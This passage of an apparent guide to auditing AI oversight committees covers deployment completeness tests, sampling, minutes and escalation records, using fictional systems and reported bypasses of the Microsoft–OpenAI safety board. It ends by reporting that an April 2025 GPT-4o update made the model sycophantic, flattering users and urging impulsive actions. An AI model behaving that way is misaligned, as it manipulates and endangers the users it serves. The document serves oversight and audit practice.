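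Former members are also worth interviewing because they no longer have a seat to protect. Many will have signed confidentiality agreements like the ones at Axon, so the auditor should ask the company to waive these for the interview and record any refusal.

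## Coverage: whether every high-risk release reached the committee

Even an independent committee can't stop a release that nobody brings to it, so the auditor has to check whether the committee saw every high-risk release. The auditor can't establish this from the committee's own files, however accurate the minutes are.

An auditor who picks 20 reviews from the minutes and confirms that each one happened learns only that those 20 reviews took place. This check can't find a release that skipped the committee, because that release wouldn't appear in the minutes. An auditor can find missing reviews by drawing 20 launches from the deployment logs and looking for the committee's approval of each one. Financial auditors also work in both directions, starting from the accounts to catch sales that never happened, and from invoices and deliveries to catch debts that the company left out.

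### Building the list of deployments

The completeness test begins with a list of everything the organisation deployed during the audit period. The auditor builds this list from records that people keep for reasons unrelated to the committee. The committee's secretary shouldn't compile it, since the secretary knows only about the systems that reached the committee.

| Records | What to extract | What they tend to miss |
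|---|---|---|
| Engineering: release logs, configuration changes, switches that turn a feature on for some users | Each model version and the date it began serving users | Models running on a partner's servers |
| Billing: invoices, usage charges, contracts | The first date on which each customer used a version | Free trials and internal use |
| Access: accounts, permissions, keys | Who could reach each version, and from when | Shared accounts and copies that users downloaded |

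Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to records of how a company allocates its computing power. These records can help auditors find internal deployments, which produce no invoices. If a finished model occupies hundreds of chips and has no customers, somebody inside the company is probably using it.

If an organisation buys its AI, the auditor also checks purchase orders and suppliers' release notes, because a supplier can turn on an AI feature without a new contract. A US federal agency's published AI inventory can serve as a first draft of the list, though it needs the same checks. Public auditors have looked at how the Australian and US tax agencies govern their AI.

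The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as one deployment, since a large company may change its software dozens of times a day. A workable rule is to count a new deployment whenever the model version, audience, capabilities (such as web access) or safeguards change, but not for changes like moving a button.

No one can prove that such a list is complete, but comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many deployments are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. Suppose the engineering records contain 160 deployments, the billing records contain 120, and 96 appear in both. The billing records then include 60% of the deployments in the engineering records. If they also include 60% of all deployments, the true total is about 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200. The two sources together contain 184, so about 16 deployments are in neither.

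The estimate assumes that being in one source doesn't change a deployment's chance of being in the other. That is doubtful here, because an experimental tool for staff may skip both the normal release system and the billing system. If so, the real gap is larger than 16.

### Relabelling and matching

Next, the auditor applies the high-risk definition to every entry on the list without looking at the company's label. Two people should do this separately and compare answers, because it is a problem if two careful readers apply the definition differently. The auditor then compares the new labels with the company's. A disagreement isn't automatically a breach, since the product team may have had a reasonable argument at the time. The auditor should ask for that argument in writing, with its date.

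For each high-risk entry, the auditor looks for an approval that came before the launch. The approval must cover the same version, audience and capabilities. The launch date is the day the first person outside the development and testing team could use the system, which may be weeks before the announcement. The auditor should also check the approval file's creation date, because anyone can type an earlier date at the top of a document.

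The following are results an audit might find at the company that built Heron, under its original charter, which required the committee to approve any Tier 3 system before it went to users outside the company. Heron and the other systems are fictional.

| Deployment | First use | Company's label | Auditor's label | Committee approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, preview for forty customers | By 10 March | Testing | Tier 3 | None; refused on 12 March | Breach |
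| Heron, coding assistant for staff | 2 February | Internal tool | Tier 3 | None | No breach, but no review |
| Kestrel, general release | 20 April | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | 14 April | Reviewed |
| Kestrel with web access | 3 June | Minor update | Tier 3 | 14 April, for the version without web access | Breach |
| Wren, invoice sorter | 5 May | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | None needed | Outside the test |

An auditor working from the minutes would have found Kestrel's April release and the refusal of Heron, both of which look good. The charter didn't require a review of the staff assistant, so the company complied, but its most worrying model was in daily use for over a month before the committee discussed it. The auditor should report this as a weakness in the charter, not as a breach.

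### What a sample can find

Checking every entry takes time, so auditors often test a random sample. How much this can miss is a matter of arithmetic.

If 3 of a company's 60 high-risk releases bypassed the committee and an auditor checks 25 of the 60 at random, the auditor misses the problem only if all 3 are among the 35 unchecked releases. The chance that the first of the 3 is unchecked is 35/60. If it is, 34 of the other 59 releases are unchecked, so the chance for the second is 34/59. If both are unchecked, the chance for the third is 33/58.

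Chance of missing all three = 35/60 × 34/59 × 33/58 = 39,270/205,320 ≈ 0.19

The auditor therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one bypass, so almost one audit in five at this company would find none.

| Releases checked, out of 60 | Chance of finding a bypass if there were 3 | Chance if there was only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 17% |
| 25 | 81% | 42% |
| 38 | 95% | 63% |
| 47 | 99% | 78% |
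| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Checking 38 releases instead of 25 cuts the chance of missing all three bypasses from 19% to about 5%, and checking 47 cuts it to about 1%. But a single bypass is much harder to find, and it may be the one that matters most. Even after checking 47 releases, the auditor would miss it more than one time in five.

Even if an auditor samples 25 of the 60 releases and finds that none bypassed review, several others may have. If five had, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 6% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out five bypasses, or one release in twelve, with the usual 95% confidence.

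With only 60 high-risk releases, the auditor should usually check them all. Looking for 35 more dated approvals may take a few days, much less time than building the list. Sampling makes more sense at larger organisations because the sample needed hardly grows with the number of releases. If 30 of 600 releases bypassed review, the same 5% rate, checking 56 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

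The calculation assumes a random sample. If the company picks the 25 releases, or the auditor picks the 25 with the tidiest files, the percentages are invalid. The sample must also come from a complete list, because a release missing from the list can't be selected. An auditor who suspects particular groups, such as previews or launches in the last week of a quarter, should check all of those and then sample the rest at random. One confirmed bypass disproves a claim that the committee reviews every high-risk release, but the auditor has to check the remaining releases to learn how common bypasses are.

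### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-known reported bypass at an AI company involves the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) told the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that triggered a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It said they had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

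#### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without the joint board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. The bypass itself is fairly well established, because Microsoft confirmed the account after its spokesman Frank Shaw first denied it.

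OpenAI's part is less clear. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, that Sam Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead and didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected but Altman gave way. The emails between the two companies would probably show who agreed to what.

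Fortune (2023) found a complaint about the chatbot from a user in India dated 23 November 2022, months before Microsoft announced the new Bing, so an outsider could have noticed at the time that it was in use there. When Semafor asked about such complaints in February 2023, Microsoft replied that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That reply doesn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4, and the complaint doesn't establish which model the user was talking to. With a log of the model version used in each Indian session, an auditor could have determined this in minutes.

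Microsoft's statement to the British government can be accurate even though the India test bypassed the board. The board did review GPT-4, so an auditor who started from the board's files would have found that review and marked the model as covered. If the auditor had started from Bing's logs instead, they would have found Indian users on the model and then looked for an approval dated before that use.

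The case also shows that a developer's own records may not be enough for an audit. Microsoft ran the test in its own product, so the evidence may never have been in OpenAI's systems. An auditor also needs the partner's deployment records, which the developer can supply only if its contract with the partner gives it a right to them.

#### Three approvals or one

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. thezvi gives the same numbers, but both accounts summarise Hagey's reporting, so they amount to one source.

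Altman has denied trying to deceive the board. He could have misremembered, or mistaken a favourable discussion for an approval. The explanation doesn't matter much for the coverage test. The directors believed that two changes to a powerful model had been approved when they had not, and would have gone on believing it if Toner had relied on the briefing.

An auditor should treat a chief executive's summary the same way and ask for a decision record for each enhancement. Listing significant features separately also helps, because with a single entry for "GPT-4", one approval would have seemed to cover all three enhancements.

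#### GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided another model didn't need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

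thezvi identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, but describes a decision not to send it to the board, and considers that decision "not crazy" in itself. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati's sworn account is better evidence than a lawyer's contention, particularly since she was describing something she did herself. Still, she was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and an approval dated before the launch would be better than either.

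The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which left the disagreement unresolved. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI.

If Murati is right, the review happened because a senior executive doubted what her chief executive told her and checked with the general counsel. A less suspicious or less senior colleague might have let the model through. The auditor should check whether the release process blocked deployment until the board recorded its approval, because that safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion.

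These episodes seem to have mattered inside OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. Coverage is also only a minimum, because a model could have gone through the safety board without a very thorough review. Robertson and Lopatto recorded Toner's testimony that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

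### How releases escape without an open breach

Microsoft and OpenAI had a rule that plainly covered a first release. Many releases escape review less noticeably, because someone describes them as something the rule doesn't cover.

The easiest way for a release to bypass the committee is to be labeled low-risk. CyberScoop's article on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 quoted the company's policy of focusing on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. This sensibly saves effort, but someone has to judge what is plausible before the full tests, and that person may work for the team that wants to launch. The auditor should sample releases that never went to review and run the early tests or reread their results. Labels that changed from high to low shortly before a launch deserve particular attention.

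CyberScoop also cited a 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it planned to prioritise safety testing only for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". That threshold rises as competitors improve. A model that could help write a computer virus might need a review in one year but not two years later, once three rivals' models can do the same, even though it would be just as dangerous. An auditor who relabels old releases should therefore judge compliance against the frontier on each launch date, and note separately that the threshold has risen.

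Teams can also split a large change into small updates. If a rule sends a model back to the committee when its score on a cyber test rises by more than 10 points, five updates that each add 4 points will raise the score by 20 without triggering a review. This can happen unintentionally, since engineers normally ship improvements as they finish them. Comparing each version with the last one the committee approved, instead of with the one before it, would fix this. Brundage and colleagues recommend fresh audit work after major changes and automated monitoring for gradual drift in a system's configuration. Only the monitoring would catch the five updates, because none of them is a major change.

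A "preview" or "beta" can have more users than many finished products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and within months it was one of the most widely used AI products. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the launch happened without any communication with them, according to Hayden Field, who covered the trial. The auditor can ignore what a release is called and count who had access. If forty companies can put their own data into a model, it is in use, and a preview with no end date and no limit on users is effectively a general release.

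Use inside the company is the hardest to find because it produces no announcement, invoice or customer complaint. It can also be the earliest use of the most capable model, when staff know least about it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never puts it into a product, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. For the completeness test, the auditor can ask for the dates when each model was first made available to an employee outside the development team and when the committee first heard of it.

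## Minutes and decision records: what they can and cannot prove

A completeness test can match a release to a committee meeting, but it doesn't establish what the committee decided or why. For that, the auditor depends mostly on minutes and decision records. The committee's secretary usually writes these some days after the meeting and the members then approve the wording, so the records are the members' own account of their conduct. They can still be strong evidence if they contain details that the auditor can check against other sources.

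### The anatomy of a minute

A useful record of a release decision identifies the system and version, the evidence members saw, any objections, the vote, the conditions, and who must meet each condition by when. The fictional company could have recorded its approval of Kestrel like this, under rules that require five members for a quorum and four votes for a decision:

> The committee met on 14 April from 14:00 to 15:50. Item 3 was the general release of Kestrel, build 4.2, without web access. Six of seven members attended throughout, one by video. The head of research answered questions and left before the vote. On 11 April the secretary had sent members the cyber test report of 8 April, including the failed runs, and the outside testers' letter of 10 April. Ms Lind objected that the testers had only two days with the final safeguards. The head of research replied that earlier builds used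 the same filters. Three members found this insufficient, which led to condition 1. The committee approved the release with four votes for, one against and one abstention, subject to two conditions. (1) The head of safety must repeat the cyber tests on build 4.2 and report to the chair by 18 April, and the release may not start until the chair confirms in writing that the results are no worse. (2) The head of product must keep web access off, and adding it needs a new decision.

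It could also have recorded the same meeting like this:

> 14 April. The Committee noted the update on Kestrel. There were no further questions.

An auditor can't tell from the second version which build the members discussed, whether anyone objected, or whether they decided anything. If the charter requires the committee's approval, the launch on 20 April was a breach, because "noted" is not an approval. If the committee has only a veto, the minute doesn't show whether the members considered the launch carefully. When the company added web access in June, the product team could also have argued that the committee had already "noted" the whole product, which condition 2 in the longer version rules out.

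Each entry in the longer minute also gives the auditor something to compare with another source.

| Entry | What to compare it with | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System, build and audience | Release log | The company shipped a different version |
| Evidence | The files that members received | Members saw only a summary, or voted before the tests ended |
| Objections | Members' emails and interviews | The secretary left out a dissent |
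| Vote | Attendance list and conflict register | There was no quorum, or a member with a conflict voted |
| Conditions | Retest results, configuration changes | The release went ahead with a condition unmet |
| Person and deadline | Tickets and dated replies | The work came late, or nobody did it |

The conditions deserve the most attention because an approval whose conditions nobody checks is in effect unconditional. For Kestrel, the auditor would look for the chair's written confirmation and check that it predates the launch.

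### Research ethics boards

AI oversight committees are too new to have a settled standard for minutes, but US research ethics boards, called institutional review boards, have had one for decades. They review studies on people, such as drug trials, and most such studies can't begin without their approval.

Federal rules give institutional review boards (IRBs) the power to halt research. A board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials may not approve a study the board has refused. Under the rule *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, in the online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a board "shall have authority to suspend or terminate approval" of research that breaks the board's requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects.

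The rules also specify what the minutes must contain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires enough detail to show:

- who attended;
- what the board did;
- how many members voted for, against and abstained;
- the basis for requiring changes or refusing a study;
- a summary of disputed issues and how the board resolved them.

*Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), by the US Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections, explains how to apply this. "Passed unanimously" is not an adequate record of a vote. A member who steps aside because of a conflict of interest doesn't count towards the quorum, and the secretary may not list that member as abstaining. Members can't vote by email before the meeting. If the chair suspends a study between meetings, the full board should hear of it, and the minutes should summarise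 the discussion. The institution must keep the minutes for at least three years after the research ends and let federal inspectors copy them.

An AI committee could adopt nearly all of this unchanged. The rule on suspensions would be especially useful, because without it a chair who pauses a deployment by telephone may leave no official record that the committee's strongest power was used.

#### What inspectors found

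Some institutional review boards have kept inadequate minutes despite decades of clear rules. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that FDA completed 1,599 inspections from fiscal years 2010 to 2021 and found problems serious enough for official action in 68 of them (4%). In its warning and restriction letters to boards, FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

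More recent figures are similar. In fiscal 2024, FDA carried out 96 inspections and gave written observations to 17 boards, or 18%. The year before, it did so in 15 of 72 inspections. The faults in 2024 included meetings with no minutes, wrong attendance lists, missing vote counts, and counts that didn't match the number of people in the room. FDA also cited a lack of authority to approve, change or refuse research, so even a power that federal law requires can be missing in practice. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists minutes with too little detail first among common findings.

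OHRP found problems far more often than the FDA did. According to GAO, 52% of OHRP's routine inspections from 2010 to 2021 found that the board had broken the rules. OHRP sends eight to ten inspectors, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and at least six months of minutes, and sit in on one or two meetings. An FDA inspection covers up to twelve months of minutes but no more than three studies. The comparison is rough, since OHRP made only 29 routine inspections in those twelve years and the agencies classify faults differently. Still, part of the gap probably exists because OHRP inspects more thoroughly.

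Inspectors' methods also affect which faults look common. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* (Weil, Rooney and colleagues, 2010) counted 762 citations in letters that OHRP sent between 2002 and 2007, mostly after complaints about particular studies. Only 12 were for inadequate minutes, while 40 were for changes researchers made to studies without the board's prior approval. Such changes are comparable to adding web access to Kestrel, and inspectors would have been unlikely to find them in the minutes.

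#### A tidy record of a bad decision

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested the system for reviewing human research by inventing a medical device, a company and a researcher with a forged licence. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they submitted the same plan for human tests to three real boards. One approved it, and its minutes showed that members had voted unanimously and thought the plan "probably very safe".

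A member of another board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and that board unanimously rejected it. An employee of the third board called it "junk". The board that approved the plan had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown that the claim was false.

An auditor who checked the approving board's minutes for attendance, a vote and a reason might have found nothing wrong. The flaw was in the evidence the members relied on, so good minutes should also record who verified the important claims. For Kestrel, the minutes might record that the outside testers ran the cyber tests themselves instead of reading the company's results.

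GAO found that neither FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had ever measured how well institutional review boards protect research participants, partly because nobody had validated a way to do it. There is therefore no good evidence that boards with better minutes make safer decisions. Detailed minutes are useful because they let someone else check the decision.

### Marchand, Boeing and the inference from silence

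Delaware courts have had to decide what it means when board records contain nothing about a serious danger. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. Shareholders who sue must allege specific facts before they can demand evidence from the other side, so they often start by asking the company for its minutes.

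Blue Bell made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper's summary of the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no process that required management to report on food safety, and no schedule for considering it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Management had received reports of listeria in the company's plants, and the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* quotes the court's observation that the minutes reflected "no board-level discussion" of them.

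According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that if a shareholder can allege facts suggesting that a board made no effort to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, those facts support an inference that the board did not act in good faith. The firm advised directors to make sure their efforts and records both reflect the priority of such issues.

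The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. Boeing had given them more than 44,000 documents before they filed the complaint. The court inferred that any record helpful to the directors would have been among those documents if it existed. Occasional reports sent at management's discretion were not a system of board oversight. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

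Neither case established at trial that the directors had ignored safety. The courts were deciding whether the lawsuits could go ahead, and at that stage they draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. Blue Bell's case settled too.

An auditor can't borrow that presumption and has to work out how much a silence is worth. This depends mainly on how much the secretary normally writes down. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that a committee did or did not discuss a failed safety test, and then finds nothing about it in the minutes. If the secretary records 95% of such discussions, the chance that one took place is:

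(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5%

If the secretary records only 30%, the chance is:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

If a committee's minutes record nearly every discussion, a discussion's absence from them is strong evidence that it never happened, but if they record few, the auditor learns almost nothing from the absence. The auditor can estimate the recording rate by taking ten discussions already confirmed by slides, emails or interviews and counting how many appear in the minutes.

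If the auditor can't tell whether a discussion took place, the missing record is still a finding, though a weaker one.

### Which records shareholders can inspect since 2025

The Boeing shareholders could use so many documents because Delaware law did not then define the "books and records" that a shareholder may inspect. If formal board papers were not enough, a court could order a company to hand over directors' emails.

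Delaware's Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, normally limits shareholders with a proper purpose to inspecting a defined list of documents. The list includes board and committee minutes, records of board and committee actions, and materials the board or a committee received in connection with those actions. To get anything else, a shareholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which may include emails.

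The amendments make formal records more important, because they are often all a shareholder will see. The amendments also give a company an incentive to put good news in the board papers and leave disagreements in chat messages. However, a company with no formal records risks having to hand over emails.

Management committees fall largely outside the list, so if an AI oversight committee consists of executives, a shareholder can normally get the committee's papers only if they went to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so its minutes are probably unavailable too.

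The limits on which records shareholders can inspect don't apply to an auditor, whose access comes from a contract or, for a public auditor, from statute. An auditor of a Delaware company should therefore ask for the messages that shareholders can no longer easily obtain. The contract should explicitly grant access to them, because the company's lawyers may otherwise offer only the records open to shareholders as a reasonable default.

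### Checking whether a record is reliable

False minutes are rare but do exist. Apple disclosed in its 2006 annual report that its records showed the board approving a stock option grant to Steve Jobs at a special meeting on 19 October 2001. That meeting never happened, and the company did not settle the grant's terms until December. Anyone who read only the minutes would have seen a properly approved grant.

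The auditor compares the briefing papers that members received with the evidence listed in the minutes, and checks which version was sent and when. Someone may have replaced a draft with a better-looking report after the vote. Members also can't have read a 200-page test report that reached them at 13:40 for a 14:00 meeting.

Calendar invitations and video call logs show who joined, when they left and how long the meeting lasted. They can show that a meeting lost its quorum even if the minutes omit this, or that a meeting took place without minutes, which is one of the faults on FDA's list. If a committee approved five high-risk releases in 15 minutes, the auditor should ask how it reviewed them in that time.

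Messages from the days around a meeting are often more candid than the minutes. If a product manager wrote "we're cleared" the day before the committee met, the decision may have been a formality, or the manager may just have been overconfident. The auditor should ask what the message referred to before drawing a conclusion.

A minutes file created a few days after the meeting is normal, since secretaries need time to write. A file created after the auditor asked for the minutes is a serious warning sign of backdating. Other serious signs are April minutes that use a product name the company chose in June, or an approval that nobody mentioned in any message until a journalist asked about it. Metadata can mislead, because copying a file to a new drive can reset its creation date. Server logs and the email that first carried the minutes are harder to alter. A late signature isn't always dishonest,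 provided the signer gives the true date, but it doesn't undo a breach. If the committee approved Kestrel on 22 April, Kestrel had no approval when it launched on 20 April.

An auditor can quickly check the meeting numbers for gaps. If they run 14, 15, 17, the auditor asks for number 16, which may turn out to be a cancelled meeting. This check works best when software assigns the numbers, because someone who numbers records by hand can remove one and renumber the rest. The auditor can also compare the vote count with attendance. Five members attended the Heron meeting and the vote was four to one, so the figures match.

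US inspectors combine several of these methods. HHS, OHRP's parent department, reported that inspectors visiting Oregon Health & Science University read six months of minutes and the files of more than 48 studies, interviewed officials, board members, staff and researchers, and attended a board meeting. They concluded that the university had a good programme. That conclusion deserves more confidence than one based on the minutes alone, because the inspectors had several chances to find a contradiction.

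#### Redaction and legal privilege

A company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security details or personal data. The auditor should ask for a log of who made each redaction and why, then check where the redactions fall. A few redacted lines in the minutes of most meetings are probably routine, but if every discussion of one troubled model is redacted, the auditor should insist on reading those discussions in full, under whatever security the company requires.

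Legal privilege is harder to deal with. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover an ordinary business decision just because a lawyer was in the room, so a company can rarely justify withholding the date, the vote or the conditions. It has good reason to withhold the legal advice, though, because showing it to an outside auditor can waive the privilege and let opponents in a lawsuit demand it. Homewood and colleagues note that a review by a law firm may have legal protection in many jurisdictions. That would ease this problem but could make the findings harder to publish.

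If the company still refuses to disclose the withheld passages, the auditor should report which meetings and releases those passages concern. A report that says only "The company withheld part of the minutes of two meetings on legal grounds" would alarm few readers, even if both passages concerned the decision to release the company's most capable model.

### Whether audits make minutes thinner

Company lawyers have a serious objection to detailed minutes. If a minute records that a member warned of a danger and the company released the system anyway, an injured person's lawyer will use it in court. Homewood and colleagues make a similar point about compliance reviews, which can help establish negligence by showing that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.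 An audit could therefore reduce the evidence it depends on.

Marchand and Boeing partly answer this objection by showing that empty records are dangerous too, at least on a company's most important risks. But a candid minute helps only the directors who acted on a warning. It hurts those who heard one and did nothing, which gives them the strongest reason to keep minutes short. Thin minutes may therefore be most common where an auditor most needs detail.

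A separate decision log avoids much of the conflict because it records each decision and its conditions but not the debate. A court could still order the company to produce the log, but little in it would embarrass anyone. However, the log also omits objections, which an auditor needs to judge whether members really challenged management. A reasonable compromise is to record each objection in one line and the answer to it in another. The ethics boards work in roughly this way. Their rules require a summary of disputes but not a transcript, and FDA doesn't require the minutes to record each member's vote by name.

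Supervised reading lowers the risk that a rival or a journalist sees the minutes. The auditor reads them in full in a room at the company and takes no copies, and every file opened is logged. Banks and defence contractors will be familiar with this arrangement. A plaintiff could still find just as much in the minutes, so supervised reading won't persuade a secretary who is nervous about lawsuits to write more.

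Interviews can recover some of what the secretary left out of the minutes. The auditor can ask each member separately who objected to a particular release, how the committee responded and whether the objection changed the outcome. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, along with a clear explanation of what their confidentiality agreements allow them to tell a reviewer. Anonymity is difficult to promise on a committee of seven. Members also forget, and some will remember objecting more strongly than they did, so the auditor should interview them within weeks of an important decision where possible.

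A company can have good legal reasons not to record every doubt that committee members voice, but it has no comparable reason to leave out which model the committee approved, the vote, or the conditions of approval. If the records lack those facts, the auditor should treat the omission as a control failure, not as legal caution.

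## Escalation records: whether warnings reach people who can act

Even good minutes record only what a committee's members discussed, and members can't discuss a danger they never heard about. The auditor therefore also has to check whether concerns were escalated, meaning that someone passed them to a person with the authority to act and asked for a decision.

Reporting passes on information without asking for a decision. Suppose the fictional company is about to launch Plover, an assistant that helps pharmacists check doses. If the weekly test summary notes that Plover sometimes gets children's doses wrong, that is a report. An escalation would be a message asking the head of safety to hold the launch until the team fixes the fault, and to answer by Monday. The difference matters because management could later cite the summary as proof that the committee knew, although nobody had asked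 the committee to act.

Whistleblowers bypass the normal chain of command, for instance by going to a regulator or using an anonymous channel. For each whistleblower's report, the auditor should look for an earlier ticket about the same concern. If a manager closed that ticket, the employee probably tried the normal route first and found it blocked.

### Following a warning upward

The trace test follows a single warning from the person who first raised it to the last person who handled it. As in the completeness test, the auditor starts with the places where warnings begin, such as failed tests, incident tickets and staff messages, rather than the committee's own files. Some warnings should be chosen at random and the rest from the riskiest groups, such as tickets closed in the last week before a launch. A few failed tests that never became tickets are also worth including.

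For each warning, the auditor records when someone first noticed the problem, when each person passed it on, and when the next person opened it. The opening time is easy to forget, but it matters because an email sent promptly does no good while it sits unread over a long weekend.

The auditor then records where the warning stopped, who closed it and what reason they gave. Most warnings should stop below the committee, since its seven members can't read the thousands of tickets a company can generate. The auditor should check whether the person who closed the ticket had the authority to do so, whether a delay would have hurt that person's own project, and whether the reason they gave was true.

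| Reason for closing | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Whether someone repeated the failed test on the version that shipped |
| Duplicate | Where the other ticket went, and whether it has the same severity |
| Could not reproduce | Whether the second tester used the same version and conditions |
| Accepted risk | Whether the person who accepted the risk had the authority to |
| None | Who closed the ticket, and how long before the launch |

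Homewood and colleagues rate escalation threads and request tickets as medium in confidentiality, and messages about urgent requests and departures from normal operation as high. A company is therefore likely to offer the tickets but resist handing over the messages, which often explain why somebody closed a ticket.

### From the agenda back to the tickets

The auditor should also work backward from an item on a committee agenda, collecting every earlier version of it. For a release, these might be the paper that members received, its draft, the product team's risk summary, and the tickets open when the team wrote that summary. Comparing them shows what each author left out.

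People often pass on a concern without its detail. A tester writes that Plover gave the wrong dose in 4 of 50 long conversations. The team's summary mentions "occasional inaccuracies in extended use", and the committee's paper lists "minor quality issues" among the topics for the next version. Each author may have thought the new wording was a fair summary. But a committee member who read only the last version would have no reason to ask about doses, and the minutes would accurately show no questions about them.

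The auditor should also compare draft agendas with the final versions and find out who removed any missing items, and why. The chair may have run out of time, or the head of product may have asked for more time to prepare.

### A warning that took nine days

Suppose the committee approved Plover after reading good results from short conversations. The following week, a tester tried longer ones.

| Day | What happened |
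|---|---|
| 0, Wednesday | The tester files a ticket about the wrong doses, marks it "severe" and asks for a delay |
| 1, Thursday | The team lead lowers it to "moderate" because short conversations show no errors |
| 2, Friday | The product manager closes it as a "known limitation" |
| 5, Monday | The tester notices and emails the head of safety |
| 6, Tuesday | Plover launches |
| 7, Wednesday | The head of safety reads the email and asks for the full results |
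| 9, Friday | The head of safety sends the warning and the results to the committee chair |

The committee approved Plover without knowing about its worst fault, and the warning arrived three days too late to stop the launch. Only the trace shows this. Plover would pass the completeness test, because the committee approved the right version before the launch. The minutes of that meeting could also be excellent.

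The company required any severe safety ticket to reach the chair within two days. The team lead lowered the ticket's severity after one day, so the rule no longer applied and nobody broke it. The auditor should therefore report a weakness in the rule's design, which lets a product team lower the severity of a ticket about its own product without anyone else's agreement. As a result, pharmacists used Plover for three days before the committee could consider the fault.

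This evidence supports the conclusion that the committee's power, however well the charter described it, was of no use against this particular danger before the launch. It doesn't establish that the committee would have delayed the launch, since members might have decided that a printed warning was enough. It also doesn't establish bad faith, since the team lead gave a reason that could have seemed sensible on the day.

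Nine days would have been fast enough for a launch on day 30, so the auditor should compare the date each warning arrived with the launch date and find out what delayed the warning. Here the ticket stayed closed for three days, the email went unread for two, and the head of safety waited two more for results. If the head of safety had opened the email on Monday and forwarded it at once, the chair would have had it the day before the launch.

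One trace describes one warning, so the auditor needs to repeat the test with others. The auditor should also be careful with averages when reporting the results, because they can hide a long delay. If nine warnings each took a day and the tenth took nine days, the average delay is 1.8 days. The report should give the number of warnings that arrived after launch and describe each of them.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

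A warning can also reach the people deciding on a launch without changing their minds. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

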